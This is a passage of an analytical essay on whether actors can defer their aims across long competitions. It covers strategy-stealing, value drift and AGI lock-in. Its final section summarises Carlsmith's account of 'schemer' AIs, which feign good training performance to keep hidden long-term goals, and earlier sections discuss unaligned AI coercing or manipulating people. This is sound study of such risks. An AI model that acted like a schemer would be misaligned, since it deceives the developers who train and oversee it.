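One commenter doubted that the plan would lead to more happiness than suffering, and raised three problems. Mutant probes with other goals might expand faster than the originals. Attackers might force each colony to use all its resources on defence. It was also unclear who would pay for the directions. The sender would gain nothing from happiness billions of light-years away, and could more easily build probes that only copied themselves.

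On the last point, Shulman answered that the first launches would require a huge collective effort, and that few people would rally behind a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. Probes that eventually did something else could offer their backers defence, scientific information or, within the galaxy, even material sent home on slow orbits over millions of years. This answer is reasonable for a large public project, but weaker if launching comes to need so few resources that a small group can do it alone, as the six hours of sunlight in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan suggests.

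His answer about defence was that stars are very far apart. He conceded that the threat of attack might rule out very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computation takes less of it. But the owners of a threatened star could still use its energy before anyone arrived to take it. They would need to be safe only until they had used it, although using it early could mean getting much less from it.

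The commenter also worried that the race itself could cause suffering. If probes are sentient, each one that runs out of energy might experience something like starving to death, and a great many would fail. Backers might also build private paradises containing minds that suffer, such as characters in violent entertainment. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy control systems would matter little compared with the lives that the settled galaxies could support. He also expected people to become less tolerant of cruelty, and thought that those who felt guilty could use a few resources to create extra happiness elsewhere. The commenter agreed that this was probably right and said they had been somewhat too pessimistic.

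But Shulman's comparison holds only if the happy lives eventually exist. If the Eudaimonians lose the race or forget their purpose, the suffering has already happened and nothing makes up for it. People who think building suffering machines is wrong regardless of what comes later could not copy a Locust design that depended on such machines.

Another reader found it bizarre to dictate the aims of beings who will live billions of years from now, since they will know better than anyone today what they want. That reader preferred to focus on survival. Sending orders after the probes would partly answer this objection, because later generations could write the orders, but the probes would still have to be built to obey someone.

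### Christiano on what selection rewards

Shulman's argument concerns a race between machines. Five months later, Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which contrasts two reasons for optimism. People might create a world that is good to live in by bargaining in their own interests, or altruistic people might use their influence to make the world good. How much the second reason matters depends on whether altruism survives competition, and many people assume selection will gradually remove it.

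Christiano thinks this is a mistake, because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and guard against predators, whatever they want the resources for. If a rival wanted to fill the universe with copies of itself, he would gather resources too and put off making people happy, or join with others to stop the rival.

He offers two explanations for why history looks different. The first is that animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them expand only by giving them drives that lead directly to expansion. Human organisations have a milder form of this problem, because growing is easier for those that value growth for its own sake than for those that must keep justifying it as a means to something else. The second is that parents and founders cannot copy their values exactly. Children have their own values, and new staff pull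 a foundation back towards what the general population wants. If people could build organisations or machines that planned well and passed on their aims intact, he would not expect selection to favour some of their values over others at all.

Selection would still favour patience. Christiano expects that the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence over the world then, if selection works efficiently. He extends the economists' result about patient investors to people who have more children, or who use political influence to shape institutions a century ahead.

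Suppose patient altruists hold 10% of the world's wealth, patient Locusts hold 5%, and impatient people hold the rest. If both patient groups' wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than that of the impatient, after 500 years the altruists hold 64%, the Locusts 32% and the impatient 4%. Selection has nearly eliminated the impatient, but the altruists still have twice as much as the Locusts. When all patient actors behave alike, the outcome depends on who is patient to begin with. The argument doesn't guarantee that these people are kind, since a movement that wants to impose one religion on the world for ever can be as patient as any philanthropist.

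Christiano treats this as a question of fact and is fairly hopeful. He expects people's long-term preferences to resemble their stated moral views more than their everyday behaviour. He thinks that if people bargained successfully, a world shaped by those preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he mainly knows academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

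He also argues that altruists would matter even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or ensure that future minds enjoy their lives, so most of the happiness in the world might come from the few who tried to create it. That makes a small share much less of a disaster than Bostrom thought, at least for someone who counts only the good lives that exist, not those that might have existed.

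One reader asked whether people would build planners with stable values before competition had changed those values, and whether such planners could keep up with rivals without stable values. Christiano put the chance that people would manage the transition between 50% and 90%, partly because he thought everyone wanted the same outcome. He thought a competitor that could not reason about the future seemed weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

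The reader then argued more precisely that the machines people can build in time to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs, even if they could last indefinitely without rivals. Christiano's answer does not address this, because a machine could plan very far ahead without being built to keep its aims fixed. Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers the weight of the instructions, but not the resources that might be needed to build a mind that reliably follows them.

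## The strategy-stealing assumption, 2017 to 2019

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by doing exactly what the Locusts do. Mathematicians had long used a similar idea, called strategy-stealing, to prove results about board games. Jessica Taylor proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017) that under certain conditions a large coalition can keep its share of a prize by copying a smaller rival. In 2019 Christiano extended this to a general claim about influence over the future and listed many ways it could fail.

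### Stealing a strategy in a board game

In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws. The mathematician John Nash found a short proof that whoever moves first can always win.

Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could claim any cell, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they had moved second. If the strategy later called for the cell they already held, they could claim any other cell and ignore that one. Both players would then win the same game, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Because one player must have a winning strategy in a game without draws, the first player has one.

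The proof works only if the game is symmetric, so that a plan that wins for Blue also wins for Red with the directions swapped. It also requires that an extra move never hurts. An extra cell in Hex can only help, but the proof fails in chess because a player would sometimes rather pass than make any legal move.

Nash's proof does not give the first player a winning strategy, and neither does the similar proof for Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns eating a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned top right square loses. Each player chooses a square and eats it along with everything below it and to its left. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If the second player has a winning reply, the first player could have opened with that same bite and left the same bar. The first player can therefore always win, either by opening with the bottom left square or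 by opening with that reply, but the proof does not show which.

*Positional Games* (2014), a survey of such games, calls strategy-stealing "very inexplicit" for this reason. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in two broad classes of games, one including Hex and the other Chomp. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. Similarly, an actor competing with a rival could have a strategy available that is as good as the rival's but no practical way to find it.

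### Ninety-nine copies of a rival

Taylor's argument is more direct, because her coalition knows what its rival is doing and copies it. In her games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize of fixed size among the players. No share can be negative. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Unknown facts about the world may also affect the shares.

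Suppose there are 100 equal groups, 99 of them on the same side. If each of the 99 independently copies the remaining group's plan, all 100 are in the same position, so each expects 1% of the prize and the 99 together expect 99%. If only one group can win the whole prize, their side has a 99% chance of getting it.

The copying groups do not need to know why the plan works. If the plan relies on a fact that only the rival has discovered, the groups benefit from that fact too. The majority also does not have to coordinate better than its rival, because each group makes its own choices.

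The guarantee depends on how many full copies of the rival the majority can form.

| Rival's share of the players | Full copies the majority can form | Share the majority can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 2 | 67% |
| 40% | 1 | 50% |

The majority can lose ground in the last two rows because some of its players are left over after it has formed its copies. Readers of Taylor's post devised a game in which this happens. In one version, five people each put in a pound and choose red or blue, and those who choose the less popular colour share all the money. Two of the players team up and choose different colours. The best the other three can do is split two to one. One member of each team then wins, so the team of three takes home £2.50, the same as the team of two.

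A minority is not guaranteed its proportional share. Suppose everyone picks a number from one to a thousand, and only those who pick the most popular number share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and take nearly everything. The minority can copy this method, but it would almost certainly choose a different number. Taylor's theorem therefore applies to Shulman's Eudaimonians if they are at least as numerous as the Locusts, but not if they launch 1% of the probes. In that case they would need another reason, such as the geometry of space, to expect to keep their 1%.

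Taylor also pointed out that a strategy can be hard to copy in practice because the best way to gain resources depends on an actor's situation, such as its location. If a mining company gets rich by digging under its own land, a competitor whose land has no ore gains nothing by digging the same way. The competitor has to copy how the company chose a plan to suit its situation, and Taylor did not think it obvious how to work that out by watching the company.

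### Christiano's claim about flexible influence

Christiano considered a world in which people compete with unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims nobody meant to give them. In his example, these systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He asked whether people could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving purposes they like. Taylor's argument suggests they could, if they can copy whatever the AI does.

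He called this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence".

Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. Christiano specified flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Shulman's Eudaimonians already know that they want happy lives and postpone only acting on that aim, whereas the people in Christiano's argument also postpone deciding what their aim is. A rival that wants paperclips may build factories that can make nothing else, but people would copy only the part of its plan that leaves their options open, such as earning money or acquiring land. If the assumption holds, deferral works for any kind of influence,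 including wealth and political power, as well as in a race between probes.

Christiano admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption but thought it a plausible default. He argued that the long-run future depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence different preferences have. Unless people cause extinction, nothing they do now has much effect on which outcomes are possible. Even settling space a few decades earlier would bring hardly any more resources on an astronomical timescale. Actors therefore mostly compete over relative influence, and much of that comes from resources, which are easy to gather for any purpose. An AI working for people can make the same investments as an unaligned one, with the returns going to people instead.

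Some strategies are harder to copy. Someone who works mainly with people who share their values has many potential partners if those values are common and few if they are rare, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not vice versa. A parliament's obscure rules may also allow manoeuvres that serve one set of values but not another. Christiano thought people might have to copy such strategies as a group, by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament.

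*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's idea, compares humanity to a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that invest as the competitor does. They should earn similar returns, so the original fund should keep about 90% of the combined wealth. It would fall behind if the competitor hid its methods, or if the fund knew the methods but had nobody able to carry them out. Better information can make up for a lack of skill, since a fund without machine-learning engineers could still use a competitor's program if it had the code and data.

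### Plans that one side cannot copy

Christiano thinks the most important way the assumption could fail is that people learn to build very capable AI before they learn to make it pursue their aims. If every sufficiently capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted that too. The same problem can arise when an actor has to work through an agent. A prince who can hire only disloyal generals cannot copy the strategy of a neighbour whose generals are loyal, even if both have the same money and maps.

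Institutions may also serve some aims better than others. If large groups work much more effectively when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, a society might pursue those goals at the expense of others. Christiano thinks this is a real problem but a smaller one, because institutions are currently much weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any individual, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends, which people then spend as they like.

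Values also differ in how easy they are to pass on. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had few ways to make his descendants share them. Christiano considers this kind of value drift the most obvious way copying has failed in the past, but he does not worry about it much. He is inclined to trust later generations, much as earlier ones gave way to his own. He also thinks machines may well make most decisions within about sixty years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

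Persuasion can favour one side even within a single generation. If a simple ideology is easier to argue for than a subtle one, its supporters can win more converts than opponents who argue just as hard. This is a serious problem for an actor that does not yet know what it wants, because it has no definite cause for people to join. It could still recruit people by offering them a share of whatever it wins.

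Simple goals may also be easier to unite around. A hundred machines that all aim to make paperclips would have little to disagree about, while the people opposing them may disagree about almost everything. In Taylor's games, disagreement among the 99 groups would not reduce their combined share, because anything one group lost to another would stay on the same side. But real conflicts use up resources, and a united rival can stay out while its opponents fight. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, since otherwise there would be some change that all of them preferred. He accepts, though, that bargaining can fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned the assumption at length in the comments, thought that coordination might stay difficult, especially across cosmic distances.

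### A prize that somebody can destroy

Taylor's theorem assumes that the size of the prize never changes, so one side can gain only what the other loses. In the real world, actors can destroy the prize or threaten to, and then two sides with identical weapons may fare very differently.

A later comment on the same forum illustrates this with a small game. A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. A moves first and can surrender, press a button, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. The button gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying the prize. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and destruction at 0.

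If A passes, B will press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. A can then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A presses the button, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering gives A 2, so it surrenders, and B wins everything without risk. Although A had the same button and moved first, it could not copy B's willingness to press it.

A would have pressed the button if it had seen no value in B's victory. The danger is therefore greatest for an actor that finds its rival's aims partly acceptable. The Eudaimonians would get nothing they want from a universe full of Locusts, so they have less reason to give in than a country whose rival would govern tolerably well.

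Recklessness is a related problem. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources can double its share by taking a 10% risk of killing everyone. Its expected share rises from 1% to 1.8%, so it may well accept the risk. If 99 other groups of the same size each independently take the same risk, the chance that anyone survives falls to about one in 38,000, and the groups cannot all double their shares anyway. A majority would do better to stop the reckless group than to copy it.

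Christiano considered recklessness a minor concern, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai objected that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI systems with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage and that this might deserve a separate entry on his list. The objection stands, because someone who wants to destroy what others are competing for has to succeed only once, and their opponents gain nothing by copying a plan that ends in destruction.

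### Hostages and manipulation

People are also easier to hurt than some of their possible rivals. An AI that cares only about paperclips could release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people might be unable to make an equally serious threat in return. People need to survive partly because they want to live, and partly because they have not yet decided what to use their influence for. Aims that depend on their later decisions are hard to carry out if they die.

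Christiano points out that the advantage could go the other way, since machines also rely on complex infrastructure that somebody could attack. As a last resort, humans could put some people in cold storage and revive them once it was safe. He thinks this would work, though most people would hate it, and he thinks it will almost certainly never be necessary. The plan resembles an extreme form of deferral, because even the people who are supposed to choose the aim would wait until the competition was over.

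If an AI serves whatever a particular person wants, a rival can redirect it by changing that person's mind, and might not need to kill anyone. People could protect themselves from manipulation by cutting off nearly all contact with others, but most want to keep talking to one another. They would have to give up more to avoid manipulation than to avoid physical danger, which they can often escape while staying in touch. The threat of manipulation also makes it a disadvantage to keep one's aims open, because an actor that plans to decide later is easier to influence than one whose aims are already fixed, like the instructions on Shulman's probes.

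Copying some of a rival's actions would not help people, even if they could do it. Killing every human, for example, might increase an AI's power but not humanity's. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests copying the rival's way of thinking rather than the action. That would work if the same way of thinking led to equally good plans for people, but some goals may have better plans available than others.

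### People who want other things

Even people who could copy a rival perfectly may not want to, because they want things in the present, such as a comfortable life, and find some means unacceptable. An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything it has.

Christiano suggests handling this by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he expects unaligned AI to gain only a one-time advantage from this. Suppose people control 99% of resources and devote a tenth of that to the long term, while an AI controls 1% and devotes all of it. Long-term influence is then split 9.9 to 1, so the AI has about 9% of it. If people devote only a hundredth, the AI has about half.

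The advantage remains a one-time gain if people set aside a long-term fund and reinvest all of its returns. But if they keep drawing on the fund to pay for present wants, they are like the investor who spends 1% a year, and their share of influence keeps shrinking.

Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be very large. People might give away much of the universe's potential value before thinking carefully enough to wish they had cared more about the long term. Christiano shared the concern. He was particularly worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this probably belonged on his list. Wei Dai's objection still holds, but it concerns whether people will choose to defer, not whether deferral would work.

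Some people will refuse a plan because of what it involves. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that runs programs that suffer, either because this is the most efficient way to gain resources or because it wants to keep opponents from copying its strategy. Christiano was not sure that a rival could use suffering to prevent copying. But if causing suffering is the most efficient way to gain resources, that alone puts people who object to it at a disadvantage. Postponing their aims would not help, because they would have to cause the suffering now in order to compete.

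### The rest of the exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai also thought that "assumption" was a misleading word, because Christiano was proposing a goal, that of enabling people to match any strategy an unaligned AI might use. Christiano said that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, but agreed that the goal needed a better name. Someone who treats the goal as an established fact may not ask whether it is achievable. If it isn't, Wei Dai wrote, people might do better to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, for example by persuading governments to coordinate.

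Their longest disagreement was about whether an AI that stays under human control can plan as well as one that does not. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people could not observe or understand, and that an AI serving those people might then be unable to copy it.

Christiano answered that the controlled AI would find its own plan by whatever procedure its rival used, or by one that worked equally well, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate each move. The person in charge could ask the AI to acquire influence for them to use later, without having to understand every step. Christiano acknowledged that achieving this is the goal of alignment research.

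Wei Dai was not convinced. In his last reply on the subject, he compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman machine. A person may see that the machine is gaining a stronger position and still have no idea how to respond. They could let their own machine choose every move, but then they would no longer control the game.

Christiano's answer shows that copying a plan does not require a person to understand it, but not that anyone can build a machine that plans as well as an unaligned one and still gives its influence back when asked. Christiano had already named the inability to build such a machine as the most important way the assumption could fail, so on this point Wei Dai's objection stands until someone solves the problem.

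Wei Dai also suggested that some important decisions may have to be made early, before an actor has done too much thinking, whereas deferral assumes that they can wait until the competition is over. If two parties can predict each other's behaviour well, one that commits itself to a demand at the start may force the other to adjust. A party that has already worked out what its opponent will do may find it too late to make a demand of its own. An actor that spends centuries thinking about how to win could therefore lose bargaining power without losing any resources.

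Another reader replied that what the actor learns matters, not how much it thinks. Designing better cooling systems for computers should do no harm, but studying how distant civilisations bargain might. The reader proposed that an actor could put off the risky questions until the competition was over, then give them to a copy of an earlier mind that had learned nothing in the meantime. This seems a reasonable precaution if the actor can tell in advance which knowledge is dangerous. But a competitor can't easily avoid bargaining with nearby rivals, and doing so may teach it things that also apply to distant ones. The objection is speculative, but nobody in the exchange fully answered it.

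Wei Dai also noted that people who copy a rival might use up resources they would later want for their own aims, since different aims need different materials. He thought this would not apply if they stopped copying before they had reached most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years. Hanson's settlers could not stop so soon, because they would still be racing for new territory long after that.

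## Whether aims survive the wait

An actor that competes as well as its rivals can still achieve nothing it wanted, because its aims may change before it acts on them. How much this matters depends on how large the risk is and what the actor gains by waiting.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an actor's wealth grows at a rate *r*, and each year there is a risk *h* that it loses either its wealth or its aims for good. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, waiting *T* years multiplies their expected value by:

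e^((r − h)T)

Waiting increases the expected value as long as the growth rate *r* is greater than the risk *h*. With growth of 5% and a risk of 1%, a century of waiting multiplies the expected value by about 55. With a risk of 6%, it multiplies it by 0.37, so the actor would have done better to spend everything at the start.

| Yearly risk of losing wealth or aims | Chance that both last 100 years | Expected value compared with spending now |
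|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 55 times |
| 3% | 5% | 7.4 times |
| 5% | 0.7% | The same |
| 6% | 0.2% | 0.37 times |

These averages don't show how often waiting fails. At a risk of 3%, the actor loses everything about 19 times in 20. Waiting looks attractive on average only because an actor that survives has 148 times as much as it started with.

Historical failures are hard to interpret. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an online exchange about long-lived charities, participants disagree about what the failure of many waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) implies. One points out that even a billion failures would be compatible with a new waqf having a real chance of lasting a thousand years. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, only about seven endowments in a thousand would last that long, but if the money grew by 5% a year, founders who cared only about the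 expected total would still have been right to wait. To estimate the risk, one would need to know how many endowments people founded, how long each lasted, and how long its founder meant it to last.

*The case for investing to give later* (2020) argues that a donor can plausibly expect a positive return and a growing share of the economy, even after allowing for confiscation and value drift. That may be right for a few decades, but nobody has good data on how often a determined actor's aims change over centuries.

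The rule is stricter when extra resources are worth less and less. If an actor needs four times the money to do twice as much good, 5% annual growth in its wealth adds only 2.5% a year to the good it can do, so waiting is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 2.5%. At a risk of 3%, a century of waiting multiplies the expected value by 0.61, compared with 7.4 if value grew in proportion to wealth. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, waiting always stops being worthwhile at some point. With 5% growth and a 1% risk, that point comes when the actor has about 148 times the smallest sum that would be any use to it. People who want to build one cathedral should start as soon as they can pay for it, since further waiting only adds risk.

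In a rivalry where relative size matters, the growth rate cancels out because the rivals are growing too. An actor that defers all its spending but has a 1% chance each year of losing its aims therefore does as badly on average as the investor who spent 1% a year and fell behind. Unlike that actor, the investor at least got some of what it wanted along the way.

Spending a little to keep the aims alive can therefore make sense. If an actor could halve a 1% annual risk of losing its aims by spending 0.2% of its wealth each year on teaching or ceremonies, it would come out 0.3 percentage points a year ahead. The prayers that Japan's hidden Christians kept up may have been worthwhile for this reason.

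The rule also understates the harm of losing one's aims by treating it as no worse than losing one's money. A foundation whose staff no longer share its founder's aims still has its money, and may spend it on something the founder would have hated.

### The technical case for stable aims

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced technology could make the risk of losing one's aims extremely small. They assume a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

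Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors think differently. Founders also leave only an incomplete record of what they wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would think about a moral problem raised by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understood its purpose in detail and consult them when a new problem came up.

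Error correction would keep these stored minds intact. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, an institution that keeps three copies and goes with the majority cuts the chance of an error to about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in a billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart to stop one earthquake or meteorite from destroying them all. Shulman had relied on similar methods to prevent mutation in his space probes. For planet-wide natural disasters, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance per century that one ends civilisation or ruins it permanently. At that rate civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years, and machines should do better than people, since they could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out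 the sun.

Error correction cannot stop a mind's values from changing in response to something it has correctly learned. To guard against such changes, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original mind before an important decision, tell them only what they need to know, and let them vote. It could give the copies the same facts in different orders, because a judgement that depends on the order of the arguments is probably unreliable. A less informed copy could also read a faithful summary of what a more experienced copy had decided. If the summary described something the less informed copy had never wanted anyone to do, this would suggest that the experienced copy's values had drifted.

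The institution would also have to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. If it already had unchallenged economic and military power, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there were people. In 2022, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain or more rented for about $10 an hour, so the institution could eventually afford to have a machine watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

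In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though not that anyone will choose to make it so. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think this is more likely than not to be feasible, and that their arguments support a probability of at least 20% fairly robustly. They are fairly confident that an institution could store information and survive disasters, but less confident that it could build AI systems that share its goals and keep them. Stability could still end if the institution met an alien civilisation that was already stronger, or if some physical event disrupted the whole universe, and usable resources will eventually run out. They also allow that all institutions that think hard enough about philosophy might come to want the same things, in which case only those that refused to think could keep their original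 goals.

An institution can have some chance of keeping its aims forever without being perfectly stable at the start, provided its risk of losing them falls fast enough. Suppose that risk is 1% a year in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that it keeps its aims forever is then about 14%, whereas with a constant yearly risk it would be zero.

The most powerful of these methods suit an institution that has already won, which is the main difficulty for an actor that is still competing. Forethought's paper says that a dominant institution could use slow, inefficient AI systems that are easy to inspect, because it could stop anyone from building better ones. It could also ban new technology or philosophy that might change its mind. A deferring actor that did these things would lose to rivals that did not. Backup copies take few resources, so it can keep them while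 competing, and perhaps consult an earlier version occasionally. But its aims have to survive years of learning and reorganisation before it can adopt the full protection without falling behind.

Some actors would also object to the methods used to preserve their aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could do great harm if those systems have feelings. An actor that wants a happy future might therefore have to mistreat such systems to preserve that aim.

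### Pacts to reverse a change

Bostrom's safety pacts also use an earlier point of view to judge a later one. An overseer, such as a copy of the agent made before a change, could reverse the change within a set period. This would work best for a single large modification, such as installing a new ability, because the copy can compare the agent before and after.

Slow change is harder to catch. Suppose the overseer compares the agent with the previous year's version and accepts any change that affects less than 1% of its aims. After a century the agent might share only 37% of its original aims, even though it passed every annual check. Comparing it with the original version would catch this, but would also flag things the agent had every reason to learn. The overseer also falls further behind the agent in knowledge over time, so it has to rely more and more on the agent's account of itself.

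An overseer that wants to win a rivalry might choose not to reverse a change in an agent's values. If the new values came with a better understanding of strategy, removing both would leave the agent weaker than its competitors.

### When learning changes an aim

An actor can only describe its aims using the ideas it has at the time, and those ideas may later become outdated. After apprenticeships died out, Boston's trustees lent Franklin's money to medical students. One could say they sensibly adapted his aim, since he wanted to help young people start their careers, or that they abandoned it.

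Engineers who test AI agents have the same difficulty. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no accepted way to distinguish acceptable adaptation from goal drift. An agent that rightly changes its priorities because of new intelligence may look the same for a long time as one that has misunderstood its commander's intention.

Preventing all change is also risky. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a mathematical model of how social norms evolve, and warn that AI systems that do not adapt could lock in the values of the time when they were built. An actor that fixes its aims before a long wait could similarly end up carrying out a plan that nobody still supports, including the people it was supposed to benefit. Changes that the actor would have endorsed do not count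 as value drift, but that test is hard to apply long after the original actor has died.

### When the means become the end

Some changes during a wait have a predictable direction. An actor that defers its aims spends all its time on growth, money or military strength, and may come to want these for their own sake. The essay *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that once a proxy becomes people's main objective, they tend to maximise it instead of what it stood for. The lawyer who planned to leave at fifty-five may have measured her success in fees for so long that a year without them feels like failure.

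Deferral is more likely than most plans to lead actors to value the means for their own sake. Someone who spends money is regularly reminded what it is for, but an actor who defers its aims gets no such reminder. Managers who love growth for its own sake also find it easier to pursue, as Christiano noted of organisations, and are never tempted to stop early. If this makes them even slightly better at their jobs, an organisation that promotes people for results will promote them ahead of colleagues who still care about the aim.

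Competition therefore continues inside an organisation even when it keeps up with all its rivals. Suppose a large foundation has many divisions, and managers who want only growth control 1% of its assets. If their divisions grow two percentage points a year faster than the others, they will control half the assets after about 230 years. Meanwhile, the foundation will look more successful than ever. Its directors could move money away from the fastest-growing divisions, but this would slow the foundation's growth, and they would need to know which managers had lost interest in the aim. Results can't show them this, because while the competition lasts, managers who are postponing the aim look the same as those who have forgotten it.

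*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this worry. It models a population of AI systems that reproduce according to how well aligned they appear to be. Without mutation, the starting mix of systems largely determined the outcome, which fits Christiano's view that selection among equally capable planners preserves whatever values they began with. With mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered the systems' average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083 on the model's own scale. The effect is small and the simulation is much simpler than any real organisation, but it shows how stronger selection for apparent alignment can favour systems with worse values when new variants keep arising.

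A group's values can also differ from the intended ones even when few of its members change their minds. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) examined simulated societies in which language models played characters with assigned values. On a strict measure, between 1.9% and 6.4% of the characters drifted from the position they took in their first two conversations, depending on the model. But the societies ended up with a different mix of values from the intended one. A check that starts after the characters have begun talking can miss a failure to give them the right values at the start. Similarly, successors who misunderstand a founder's aim on the first day may preserve the misunderstanding for centuries. This adds to the case for open deferral that Kuran's theory suggested.

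### The goal-guarding hypothesis

Writers on AI safety have examined a severe version of this problem, in which the competition directly reshapes the competitor's mind. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that behaviour they reward becomes more likely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a system that has acquired long-term goals of its own and performs well in training only because this might give it power to pursue them later. He calls such a system, which would be secretly deferring its aims, a schemer.

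Training depends only on consequences within a limited period, which Carlsmith calls an episode, but it can still produce goals that extend well beyond that period. If developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might come to want as many coins as possible over all time, because both goals can lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some humans care about what will happen a trillion years from now.

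A schemer's plan makes sense only if its goals survive training well enough for it to want them to succeed afterwards. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of this claim. The strict version, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that a system's goals stop changing once it starts performing well for strategic reasons. The looser version is that they may keep changing, but not enough to make the plan pointless.

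The argument for the strict version is that a system already trying its hardest to earn reward has nothing to gain from a different goal. Training would then improve its skills without changing its goal. This assumes that skills and goals are separate parts of the mind. Carlsmith tests the assumption by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks and feel disgust at badly stacked ones, because the same tastes and habits of attention make up both a person's skills and their values.

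Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out to Carlsmith that if many different long-term goals lead to equally good performance, nothing in training preserves any particular one. Training could turn a system that aims to make paperclips into one that aims to make staples without affecting its score. A system that foresaw this would have little reason to cooperate with training, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't. The same problem applies to any contest that rewards only results, because competition keeps an actor good at competing but doesn't stop its postponed aim from changing.

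A schemer may also be slightly less efficient than a system that simply wants the reward, because it has to work out why it should cooperate and whether to stop. If training is sensitive to this difference, it could remove the hidden goal.

The looser version is easier to defend. People tolerate small changes in their values throughout their lives, and an agent that refused to help any later self with slightly different goals would achieve little in a world that kept changing its goals. Carlsmith's example is a system that wants paperclips and expects training to make it want blue ones. Some resources would go to paint, but the system would still much prefer this to a future without paperclips. Under the break-even rule, if a century of waiting multiplies an actor's wealth by 148, and its later aims are worth only half as much to it as the original ones, waiting still yields 74 times as much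 value by its original aims.

How much the goals change may depend on how strong the pressure is. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights activist who works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause, while a machine like the altruist's makes them better at the job. If the machine allows some inefficiency, the activist might become hardened to the animals nearby but still donate the money. If it corrects every lapse, they might stop caring about animals entirely. Cooperating could still be the activist's best choice, because the machine might change them more if they resisted. Carlsmith later concludes that it is "at least non-obvious" whether performing well would protect a system's goals as much as the plan requires.

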